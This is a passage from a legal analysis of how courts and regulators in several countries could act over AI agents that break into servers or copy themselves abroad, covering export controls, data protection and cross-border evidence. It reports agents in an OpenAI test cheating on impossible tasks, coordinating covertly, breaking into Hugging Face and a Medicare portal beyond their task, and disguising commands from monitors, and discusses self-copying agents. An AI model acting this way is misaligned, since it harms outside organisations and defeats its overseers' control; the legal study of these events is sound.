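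If the German operator intended the break-ins, American prosecutors could charge it over the server in Texas, and perhaps over some of the foreign servers. They could easily show an effect on American commerce for a cloud provider with customers worldwide, but less easily for an Australian clinic that treats local patients.

The hacking law's wording on victims' right to sue is much like that of the racketeering law in *RJR Nabisco*, so a defendant in a private suit could argue that the claimant must have suffered its loss in the United States. If a court agreed, the Texan company could sue under the hacking law but the Finnish company and the clinic could not, even if the same operator caused all three losses on purpose.

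The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Congress has explicitly extended this power to foreign commerce if the practice causes reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States or involves material conduct there. The FTC can therefore act against a California developer for careless or dishonest conduct in California even when the injured consumers are abroad.

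### California's SB 53 and Australia's computer offences

California's SB 53 regulates frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the plan must cover models they use only internally. SB 53 is much clearer than the EU AI Act about such models.

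Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. Taking a model's weights without authorisation, or losing control of a model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In the four-country example, the developer might have nothing to report under SB 53 if no patient was hurt.

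SB 53 does not limit its definition of a developer to companies based in California. California courts presume that state statutes apply only within the state unless the legislature clearly meant otherwise, and federal courts apply a similar presumption to federal statutes. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law merely because it put pressure on farmers in other states who wanted to sell pork there. California could probably apply SB 53 to a Texan developer that sells its model to Californians. Its position would be weaker against a Chinese company that had only posted its model's weights on a public website.

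The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The first public dispute came in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law in releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rejected the allegation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

Australia's computer offences extend further abroad than any of these laws. Under the federal Criminal Code, they apply if the conduct took place at least partly in Australia, if it had a result there, or if the offender is an Australian citizen or company. The clinic's loss in Australia is enough. The Attorney-General must consent to the prosecution of a foreigner whose conduct took place wholly abroad, and foreigners have a defence if the country where they acted has no corresponding offence. Germany also punishes hacking, so that defence would not help the operator. The intent requirement is as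 much of a problem for Australian prosecutors as for American ones.

### The Hugging Face attack

Events in 2026 have begun to test some of these laws. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the public library of models. Hugging Face is an American company with an office in Paris and users worldwide.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, sent researchers to OpenAI for six days to study what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal one. It meant to isolate the agents from each other. Some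 tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

On the evening of 8 July, one agent started a message board inside the software that supplied the agents with program packages. About 1,200 agents found it and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to forge the proof codes, but wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of their attempts to learn how the scoring worked. It began on 11 July, involved about 700 agents, and wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. Many of them recognised that it was outside their assigned task but took part anyway.

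California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July. It said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

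OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence, and the agents had tampered with a little of it. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. It had around 1,300 transcripts, far too much text for its staff to read, so it relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI gave METR this material voluntarily, but a foreign regulator would have to request it using whatever powers it has over a company on another continent.

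### The Medicare portal and other incidents

In June, an OpenAI agent entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

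There are other incidents besides these two. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint mentions the software library RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents got into their systems, and California alleges that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Anthropic's model broke into three outside organisations.

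None of these agents is known to have left a copy of itself on a victim's machine. The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked from OpenAI's test environment, and their runs ended there. These incidents are much easier for the authorities to handle than the four-country example would be, because the company at the centre of each one could still stop its agents.

### Who has acted

| Who | Action by early December 2026 | Legal basis | Link to the events |
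|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | subpoena to OpenAI in September; lawsuit on 16 November | public nuisance; Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI's headquarters are there |
| Iowa and other states, including Alabama | letter in August telling OpenAI to keep evidence | no claim yet | OpenAI has customers there |
| LASST, a legal non-profit | lawsuit against OpenAI in San Francisco | California's computer crime law | OpenAI's headquarters are there |
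| Federal Trade Commission | demands for documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October | consumer protection law | both companies are American |
| Australian government | public criticism; plans for stricter AI rules | no proceedings announced | an agent entered an Australian government portal |
| European Commission | requests for information to both companies in October; formal investigations in preparation | EU AI Act | both companies sell models in the EU; Hugging Face has customers there |

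California has gone furthest. Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about its testing. He wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If a court agrees, private claimants elsewhere would find it easier to argue that a developer should have expected its agents to break into other computers.

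Both of California's claims rest on laws much older than SB 53. Neither depends on whether OpenAI had released the models, so the argument over testing that troubles the Commission hardly arises in California. Bonta also has leverage that no foreign authority has. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that when he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model. Even so, he complains that OpenAI answered his subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

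The other states have moved more cautiously. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led the group that wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, which includes Alabama, Texas and Pennsylvania. MLex counts 15 attorneys general in all, while Park, writing for the news site Forkast, lists 15 states besides Iowa, all with Republican attorneys general. The letter tells OpenAI to keep evidence, which is a usual first step towards a lawsuit. None of these states is OpenAI's home, so any suit in their own courts would have to rely on OpenAI's business there, much as the Texan company's suit against the developer would.

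The suit by LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) relies on a Californian statute that is unusually direct about cross-border access. Anyone who "causes, by any means" access to a computer in one jurisdiction from another counts as having accessed it in both, so a developer in San Francisco could hardly argue that its agents' break-in happened somewhere else. But the statute covers only knowing access, and it gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer or data. LASST does not own or lease Hugging Face's servers, so it may need another law to bring its case. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

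The FTC confirmed in September that it was investigating several AI companies over possible harm to consumers, and it demanded documents on 14 October. According to Park, the White House was seeking voluntary cooperation from the industry on the day the states' letter became public.

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient. In October it asked about security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Stanciuc writes that the Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had hit any organisations based in the EU. The answer could matter for its claim that the escapes affected the EU market, but it would not settle whether the Act covers tests.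 On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Several authorities with a plausible interest have taken no public enforcement action. No prosecutor is known to have charged anyone over the break-ins at Hugging Face or the Medicare portal, although criminal law in both the United States and Australia covers such break-ins if someone intended them. German authorities have not announced any action over DseWiki. The Australian government has announced only new legislation, although it has a victim on its own territory and its existing law extends to conduct abroad.

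Neither company has publicly argued that a regulator lacks jurisdiction. OpenAI says that California has singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. It could not contest the California court's jurisdiction anyway, because it is based in the state. Outside lawyers have argued that the EU has no power over tests. The companies may well adopt that argument if the Commission opens formal investigations, because a fine of 3% of turnover would be worth contesting.

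The binding steps so far have come from authorities in the developers' own country, while authorities where the harm occurred have mostly asked questions. This is partly because the developers' staff, records and money are in California, so an order from a Californian court is easy to enforce. An injunction that made OpenAI contain its agents better would also protect people in Australia and Germany, even if they had no say in it. This approach requires a developer with an office and a state willing to sue one of its largest companies. Neither condition is met when an anonymous operator runs an open-weight model, and none of the 2026 cases involves such an operator.

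### Regulators in the four-country example

The table assumes that the agent copied itself without being told to, and that the developer sells its model in the EU.

| Authority | Whom it could act against | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | developer | has to show a failure to assess or reduce risks |
| California's attorney general | developer | SB 53 requires a report only in narrow cases; the older laws need a nuisance or a deceptive practice |
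| FTC | developer | needs an unfair or deceptive practice |
| American federal prosecutors | operator | intent |
| German, Finnish and Australian prosecutors | operator | intent |

Every prosecutor faces the same obstacle, so most of the public pressure would fall on the developer, even if the operator had been more careless. The AI Act covers the operator as a deployer in Germany, but few of its duties for deployers apply outside high-risk uses.

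The German data protection authorities may have the best case against the operator. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to a company established in the EU wherever it processes personal data, so it could cover the copying of Australian patients' records in Finland. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a fine under the GDPR requires intention or negligence, and negligence is much easier to prove here. The operator would answer that it never decided to collect anyone's medical records, and that the law applies to whoever determines why and how to use the data. No authority has had to decide whether a company determines the purposes of an agent that acted unasked.

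Victims have to deal with regulators too. The clinic must notify Australia's privacy regulator if the break-in is likely to cause patients serious harm. If the Finnish server held personal data, its owner generally has 72 hours to report the breach to the Finnish data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The authority may then ask how well the company had protected the machine, so the first company that officials question about an unauthorised copy may be one that had never heard of the agent.

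If nobody can find the operator, the prosecutors have no suspect and the data protection authorities have no one in Germany to fine. The Commission, the FTC and California can still act against the developer. They have less power if the agent runs on an open-weight model that a company in a fifth country published years ago, because they may have no authority over that company, and the company may have no access to the copies.

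## Does the crossing itself break any rules?

Most authorities that could act against the developer or operator would first have to show misconduct, such as hacking or deceiving the public. Export controls and data protection laws instead regulate the movement of information across a border, whatever happens afterwards. Export controls limit which technology may leave a country, and data protection laws limit where companies may send information about people. A self-copying agent could fall under both, since it takes its weights and may also take files it has collected.

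### What counts as an export

The United States has gone furthest in applying export controls to AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology that can have military as well as civilian uses. The bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (Part 734) defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner, so sending a file abroad over the internet counts. Moving an item from one foreign country to another is a reexport. Showing technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country.

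The regulations cover all items of American origin, wherever they are, and everything physically in the United States, even in transit. Weights trained in California therefore remain covered after they reach Germany. If a German company trained its own private model and its agent copied itself to a server in Texas, the regulations would cover the weights there, and copying them from that server to another country would be an export.

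An item can be covered by export controls without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Most ordinary software can go to most countries without a licence.

American export regulations don't cover published technology and software, with a few exceptions such as some encryption software. Technology and software count as published once they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on, for example on an open website. Weights that anyone can download from Hugging Face meet this test, so an agent built on such a model can copy its weights across any border without triggering the regulations. This is true whether the new machine gets the weights from the old one or from Hugging Face. If an operator retrains a public model and keeps the result private, however, the new weights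 are unpublished and the exclusion doesn't apply to them.

Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is also not an export if strong encryption protects it all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, no third party gets the key, and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The sender and recipient can be the same person, so a company can keep encrypted weights on a foreign cloud server.

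An agent could easily send its weights over an encrypted connection, but the new machine has to decrypt them to run the model. If a stranger owns that machine, they can then access both the key and the weights. A running copy therefore probably doesn't qualify for the exclusion, though an encrypted backup left abroad might.

### The control on weights, from 2025 to today

Model weights had no entry of their own on the American control list until January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added one. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It also covered some weights produced abroad in data centres that used advanced chips subject to American rules.

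The rule exempted published weights. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, the bureau reasoned that the benefits of publishing open models currently outweighed the risks. The models that have copied themselves in tests were all open-weight, so the rule would not have applied to them.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that officials were told not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore the rule.

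A Commerce Department letter of 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country of its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied to foreign citizens everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Lawfare calls this the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it.

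The department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for something that may otherwise need none. Such letters had usually restricted sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

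Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In late June the department let approved organisations use Mythos again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls at the end of the month, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for security risks and dealing with them (DW).

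Anthropic's customers had only been sending prompts to the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as unsettled whether a provider exports anything by answering a prompt from abroad. The bureau had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they could not download it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This question does not arise when an agent copies itself abroad, because its weights leave the country.

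The latest change came on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 2,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a single copy on a hijacked server would be far below it. The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, which is part of the same change, matters more for agents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the entry for model weights is gone.

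As of early December 2026, no general American control applies to model weights as such. Unpublished weights can go to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries such as Iran, to organisations blacklisted by the government, or for certain military uses. The department could also send another company a letter like Anthropic's at any time.

Public weights may not stay exempt from export controls. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the American and Chinese governments signalled in July that they planned to rein in open models, and that China was considering export restrictions. Such rules would do little about models already in circulation because, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

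The harness may be easier to control than the weights. American and EU export control lists both include software specially designed to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run. A general harness that lets a model type commands would hardly qualify, but a toolkit built for breaking into servers might, unless its makers had published it.

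### If no person sent the weights, who exported them?

The American definition of an export does not mention a sender, so if an agent transmits unpublished weights from Texas to Finland, an export has probably taken place even though nobody decided to send them. But the government can only penalise a person or a company. The regulations describe the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending, and here nobody exercised that control.

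The government's best argument is that civil liability under these rules is strict. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the government could penalise a company for an illegal export without proving that the company knew it was breaking the law. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation. Civil penalties can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more.

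Strict liability removes the need to prove knowledge, but the defendant must still have done something. A company that ships a box to the wrong country meets that requirement. The operator of an agent started a program that later sent a file, and the owner of the Texan server did nothing except own it. The regulations also forbid causing a violation. That would cover an operator who told the agent to spread wherever it could. If the agent copied itself unasked, the operator could argue that starting the program was too remote from the export to count as causing it.

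The government would also struggle to penalise a developer for guarding its weights badly, because the regulations impose no general duty to secure controlled technology. A person who makes certain encryption software available for transfer abroad has exported it unless they took adequate precautions, but no such rule exists for model weights. Handing over passwords or decryption keys, which the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "access information", requires a licence only if the person doing so knows that it will lead to an unauthorised release. An operator who gave an agent a password for some other purpose would not normally have known that.

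The State Department, which controls weapons technology under separate rules, took a stricter position in 2016, writing that if a foreign person actually gains access to controlled data, whoever provided the access is the exporter. If the Commerce Department applied the same reasoning to weights, it could pursue an operator who gave an agent access to them. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a company whose defences the agent had broken.

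When technology is stolen, American authorities usually treat the thief rather than the owner as the wrongdoer. After a Google engineer copied confidential AI files while working with Chinese start-ups, prosecutors charged him with theft and treated Google as the victim. Stolen technology remains subject to export controls. Anyone who knows that an item left the country illegally and then stores, uses or passes it on commits a separate violation. A host that discovered controlled weights on its server and kept running them would therefore be in a worse position than one that had never noticed them.

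No authority or court has decided who the exporter is when an agent takes its own weights, which resembles theft except that no person did the taking. Under the current text, the government has a good case against an operator who ordered the copying and a weak one against anybody else. The EU's rules on dual-use exports are clearer. For electronic transfers, they define the exporter as the person who "decides" to transmit the software or technology, so if nobody decided, there is no exporter. In any case, the EU's control list has no entry for model weights.

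### When personal data leaves with the agent

The GDPR restricts sending personal data out of the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Companies can generally send it only if the European Commission has found the destination country's data protection adequate, or if they use safeguards such as a standard contract that binds the recipient.

The regulation does not define a "transfer". The European Data Protection Board, where the EU's privacy regulators coordinate their work, set three conditions in its *Guidelines 05/2021* (final version 2023):

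1. The GDPR applies to the exporter's handling of the data.
2. The exporter discloses the data, or otherwise makes it available, to another organisation.
3. That organisation is in a country outside the area.

In one of the board's examples, an employee of a Polish company travels to India and opens company files there on a laptop. No transfer takes place, because the employee is part of the company and not a separate recipient. The company still has to protect the data, and may have to conclude that staff should not take it to some countries.

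A deployed copy can easily meet all three conditions. If the German operator rents a server from an Indian provider and lets its agent store customer records there, the operator has made them available to a foreign company and needs a contract with the right safeguards.

If the agent carries the records to India without being told to, the second condition is in doubt, because the operator did not choose to disclose them. A regulator could argue that the operator "made them available" by giving a poorly supervised agent access to them. But the transfer rules are written for an exporter that can assess the destination and sign a contract with the recipient, and the owner of a hijacked server doesn't know it has received anything.

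Such an event fits the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach much better, since that covers any breach of security leading to the unlawful loss or unauthorised disclosure of data. The organisation responsible for the data has to notify its regulator, and also the people affected if the risk to them is high.

The classification affects the possible fine, which can reach 4% of worldwide turnover for an illegal transfer but 2% for poor security. A breach alone also does not prove that security was poor. The EU's Court of Justice held this in 2023, after hackers took the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, but it also held that the agency had to prove its protection was adequate. An operator would similarly have to justify what it let its agent access.

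The weights may themselves contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, since it may be possible to extract people's details from it. Regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, so an agent that copies only its weights could still cause a breach.

Some countries also have data-localisation laws, which require companies to keep certain data on machines within the country. India's central bank, for example, requires payment companies to store payment data only in India, so the bank could question a payment company whose records an agent carried abroad.

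### The hops in the four-country example

Suppose the German operator runs the model on its own machine and the agent takes the same route as in the Palisade run. The American host is the company in Texas. The table shows current American export controls.

| Hop | Public weights | Unpublished weights from California |
|---|---|---|
| California to Germany, when the developer supplies the model | not covered | export; normally no licence needed |
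| Germany to Canada | not covered | reexport; normally no licence needed |
| Canada to Texas | not covered | neither export nor reexport, because the weights return to the United States |
| Texas to Finland | not covered | export; normally no licence needed |
| Finland to India | not covered | reexport; normally no licence needed |

None of these crossings breaks American export rules, whether or not the weights were public. If the agent had picked a server in Iran, or one belonging to a blacklisted company, copying unpublished weights there would have been an illegal export or reexport, and the government would have had to find someone responsible. The regulations still would not apply to public weights. If the unpublished model had been Fable 5 and the agent had moved in mid-June 2026, the crossings into Canada, Finland and India would also have been illegal, because each would have needed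 a licence and nobody had applied for one.

Personal data causes more trouble on this route. If the agent took the operator's customer records out of Germany, the operator would have a breach to report as soon as the agent reached Canada, the first hop. When the copy in Finland takes patient files from the clinic, the data leaves Australia. The Australian privacy regulator also distinguishes between disclosing data abroad and losing it to an intruder, so the clinic would have to answer for its security, not for an unlawful disclosure overseas. If the Finnish copy then sends the files on to India, the Finnish company is unlikely to count as an exporter under the GDPR, because it neither chose to hold them nor knew they were there.

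## Does it matter where the server is?

Export rules depend on where the weights go. Police trying to find out who launched the agent will want server logs, its original instructions and a copy of the weights, but this evidence is spread over machines in several countries. They normally can't search a machine abroad, so they have traditionally asked the other country's authorities to do it, a process called mutual legal assistance. Cloud storage made such cases much more common, since a suspect's emails could be in a country that had no other link to the crime. The court cases over those emails are the closest thing to case law on a program without a fixed location.

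### Microsoft's emails in Ireland

In December 2013, a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer whose account federal agents linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft turned over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to turn over the emails, which it stored in a data centre in Dublin.

The magistrate, James Francis, ordered Microsoft to comply. He reasoned that this kind of warrant works much like a subpoena, an order to hand over documents. The company collects its own files and delivers them, so no government agent enters the data centre. American courts had long made people produce papers they kept abroad, and in a 1983 case about a Swiss commodities trader an appeals court had described the test as "control, not location".

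The federal appeals court in New York disagreed. In *Microsoft v. U.S.* (2016), Judge Susan Carney applied the presumption that American statutes do not apply abroad, which had defeated the Australian investors in *Morrison*. The government accepted that nothing in the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law behind the warrant, extended the law abroad. The court found that the law's main purpose was to protect users' privacy, and that Microsoft would invade the customer's privacy in Dublin, where it would collect the emails, regardless of the customer's nationality or the location of Microsoft's head office.

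One of the three judges, Gerard Lynch, called it a very close case. Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States, and he would have seen the matter differently if the customer had been an American living there, but nobody knew the customer's nationality. When the government asked the full court to reconsider, the judges split four to four, which left the ruling in place.

The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but never decided it. In March, Congress passed the *CLOUD Act* (2018), which requires providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" whether it is inside or outside the United States. The government obtained a new warrant, and in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018) the Court dismissed the case as moot because no dispute remained between the parties.

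### Google's moving data

Meanwhile, a court in Pennsylvania had dealt with data that had no fixed location. The FBI had warrants for the Google accounts of suspects in a fraud and in a theft of trade secrets. The suspects and their victims lived in the United States. Google handed over only the data it could confirm was on American servers.

Google's network splits some files into pieces and stores them in different countries. It also automatically moves data between data centres to make the network run better. The data might therefore change country between the day a judge signed a warrant and the day Google received it, and for some services Google could not tell where a user's data was at a given moment. Only staff in the United States could retrieve the data for the police.

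In *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google* (2017), Magistrate Judge Thomas Rueter assumed that the New York court was right about the statute's concern with privacy, but he disagreed about where the invasion of privacy happens. He reasoned that bringing the data to California was not a seizure, because the customers still had their data and Google routinely moved it. The search would take place in Pennsylvania, when FBI agents read the files. Rueter added that nobody could say which foreign country's sovereignty was at stake. Mutual legal assistance would be useless for the same reason, since the government didn't know which country to ask, and the data might have moved by the time it found out. A district judge upheld the order in August 2017. According to Bracewell's *Pennsylvania District Court Agrees That Google Must Give Up Foreign Server Data*, he treated the location of the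 provider and the place where it discloses the data as decisive.

This is the closest existing parallel to an agent that copies itself. In both cases software picks the country, no person has a reason for the choice, and the data or agent may have moved before an official finishes the paperwork. Rueter's solution was to locate whoever could retrieve the data, rather than the data itself.

### Yahoo and Skype in Belgium

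American courts could easily exercise jurisdiction over Microsoft and Google, but Belgian courts applied a similar idea to companies that had no office or equipment in Belgium.

In 2007, a Belgian prosecutor asked Yahoo in California to identify the users of email accounts used in a fraud. Yahoo replied that the request should go through the American government. A court fined the company, and the case went through the Belgian courts for years. The Court of Cassation, the highest criminal court, twice overturned acquittals before upholding a conviction in December 2015. It held that Yahoo took an active part in Belgian economic life, since it used the address yahoo.be, wrote in local languages and showed advertisements based on its users' location. It also held that the offence of withholding the information took place in Belgium, where the prosecutor should have received it.

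Skype, which was based in Luxembourg, lost a similar case in 2019. An investigating judge had wanted the contents of a suspect's calls, but Skype supplied only registration details. It argued that it had no equipment in Belgium, that Luxembourg law forbade it to help, and that its technology made interception impossible. The Belgian courts ruled that Skype had created the impossibility itself by how it set up its service.

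That reply should worry AI developers more than the 30,000-euro fine worried Skype. A developer whose model has spread could also say that it has no technical means of reaching the copies, and a court could ask why the developer built the system that way. The argument would be strongest against a company that runs an agent service but never built a way to recall an agent. It would be weak against a company that only published model weights years ago, because Skype, unlike that company, was still providing the service to the suspect.

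### When another country forbids disclosure

Legislators in the United States and Europe have since adopted the control rule, under which a provider must hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. In *Wintersteiger*, the Court of Justice similarly declined to give weight to the location of Google's server.

Under this rule, a provider cannot obey both countries if one orders disclosure and the other forbids it. The CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or change an order for the contents of a customer's communications. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and that complying would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge then weighs both governments' interests, the penalties the provider would face abroad, the customer's ties to the United States and whether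 investigators could get the data in a less harmful way. Lawyers call this restraint towards other countries' laws comity.

A foreign government qualifies under the CLOUD Act only if it has a data agreement with the United States. Daskal (2026) reports in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* that only the United Kingdom and Australia have one. For a German or Finnish customer, the provider has to rely on the vaguer comity doctrine that American judges developed, which the Act leaves untouched.

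The agreements also let each government send orders directly to the other country's providers. Britain had sent American companies 20,142 requests by October 2024, but Lawfare reports that only 37 were for stored data and the rest were mostly wiretaps. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* counts 63 American requests in the other direction and finds that Britain still uses mutual legal assistance as often as before. So there is little evidence yet of how well the agreements work for stored data, the kind of record a self-copying agent leaves behind. The foreign government is also not allowed to target Americans or anyone in the United States, and the Act counts a company incorporated there as American.

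The EU also restricts disclosure. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, European authorities can recognise or enforce a foreign order for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A company may still have another legal ground for sending the data. But an American provider holding a European customer's records can face contempt of court in the United States if it withholds them and a large fine in the EU if it hands them over. An agreement between the EU and the United States would remove much of this conflict. In March 2026, Daskal described the talks as stalled, and in June *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) still listed the agreement as under negotiation.

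### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Article 48 restricts foreign orders for data in Europe, but the EU lets its own judges demand data held abroad. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), the e-Evidence Regulation, a judge in one member state can order a provider in another to produce data "regardless of the location of the data". The regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It also covers providers from outside the EU that have many users there or target a member state, and these providers must name a representative in the EU to receive orders.

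The provider has 10 days to deliver, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. A separate order requires it to preserve data for 60 days, which the authorities can extend by 30 days. National penalties can reach 2% of the provider's worldwide turnover. Judges can demand the contents of files only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years or for listed crimes, which include attacks on computer systems. If an order would make the provider break the law of a country outside the EU, a court weighs the two countries' interests, much as an American judge would.

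Weights count as evidence under the regulation, since it covers "any data in a digital format" that a provider stores for a customer. It applies to a hosting company if storing data is a defining part of the company's service, which is true of most cloud servers but debatable for a firm that rents out graphics processors by the hour. The official system for exchanging data may not handle a file of more than 100 gigabytes well, but the preamble allows other means of delivery in that case.

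The regulation applies directly, but the rules requiring providers to name a representative needed national laws, due by 18 February 2026. That month, Bird & Bird (2026) found that only Croatia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had adopted them, and that Germany was close to doing so. In March the European Commission began proceedings against 22 member states, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). On the day the regulation took effect, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) still described significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries.

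Some authorities had nevertheless begun using it to send orders by late September, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026). French magistrates were not among them. They complained that German and Italian judges could already obtain data in ten days, while France had not passed the law they needed (Loupia, 2026, *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques*). ZwillGen points out that such delays don't excuse providers, whose own duty to respond already applies.

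### The cybercrime treaties

About 80 countries, including Finland, Germany, Australia, Canada and the United States, have joined the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty. India has long stayed outside it. Members can use 24-hour contact points to ask each other to preserve data quickly, then request the data itself through mutual legal assistance.

Article 32 is the treaty's one real exception to the rule against investigating on foreign territory. Police may look at public data anywhere, and may access or receive private data held in another member country if someone with lawful authority to disclose it consents voluntarily. The committee that oversees the treaty reads this narrowly and says a cloud provider usually can't consent for its customers, because it only holds their data.

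The FBI went further in 2000. It lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, captured their passwords and copied files from their computers in Russia. One of the men was Ivanov, whom prosecutors also charged in Connecticut. An American judge accepted the evidence because copying data, in the judge's view, is not a seizure. Rueter later relied on the same reasoning in the Google case. Russia opened a criminal case against one of the FBI agents.

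Two newer treaties could speed up police access to data held abroad. One is the Budapest Convention's Second Protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022. It lets police ask a provider in another member country directly for a subscriber's identity, but it speeds up requests for the contents of files only in emergencies. The protocol needed five ratifications to take effect, and more than two years after it opened for signature it had two, from Serbia and Japan.

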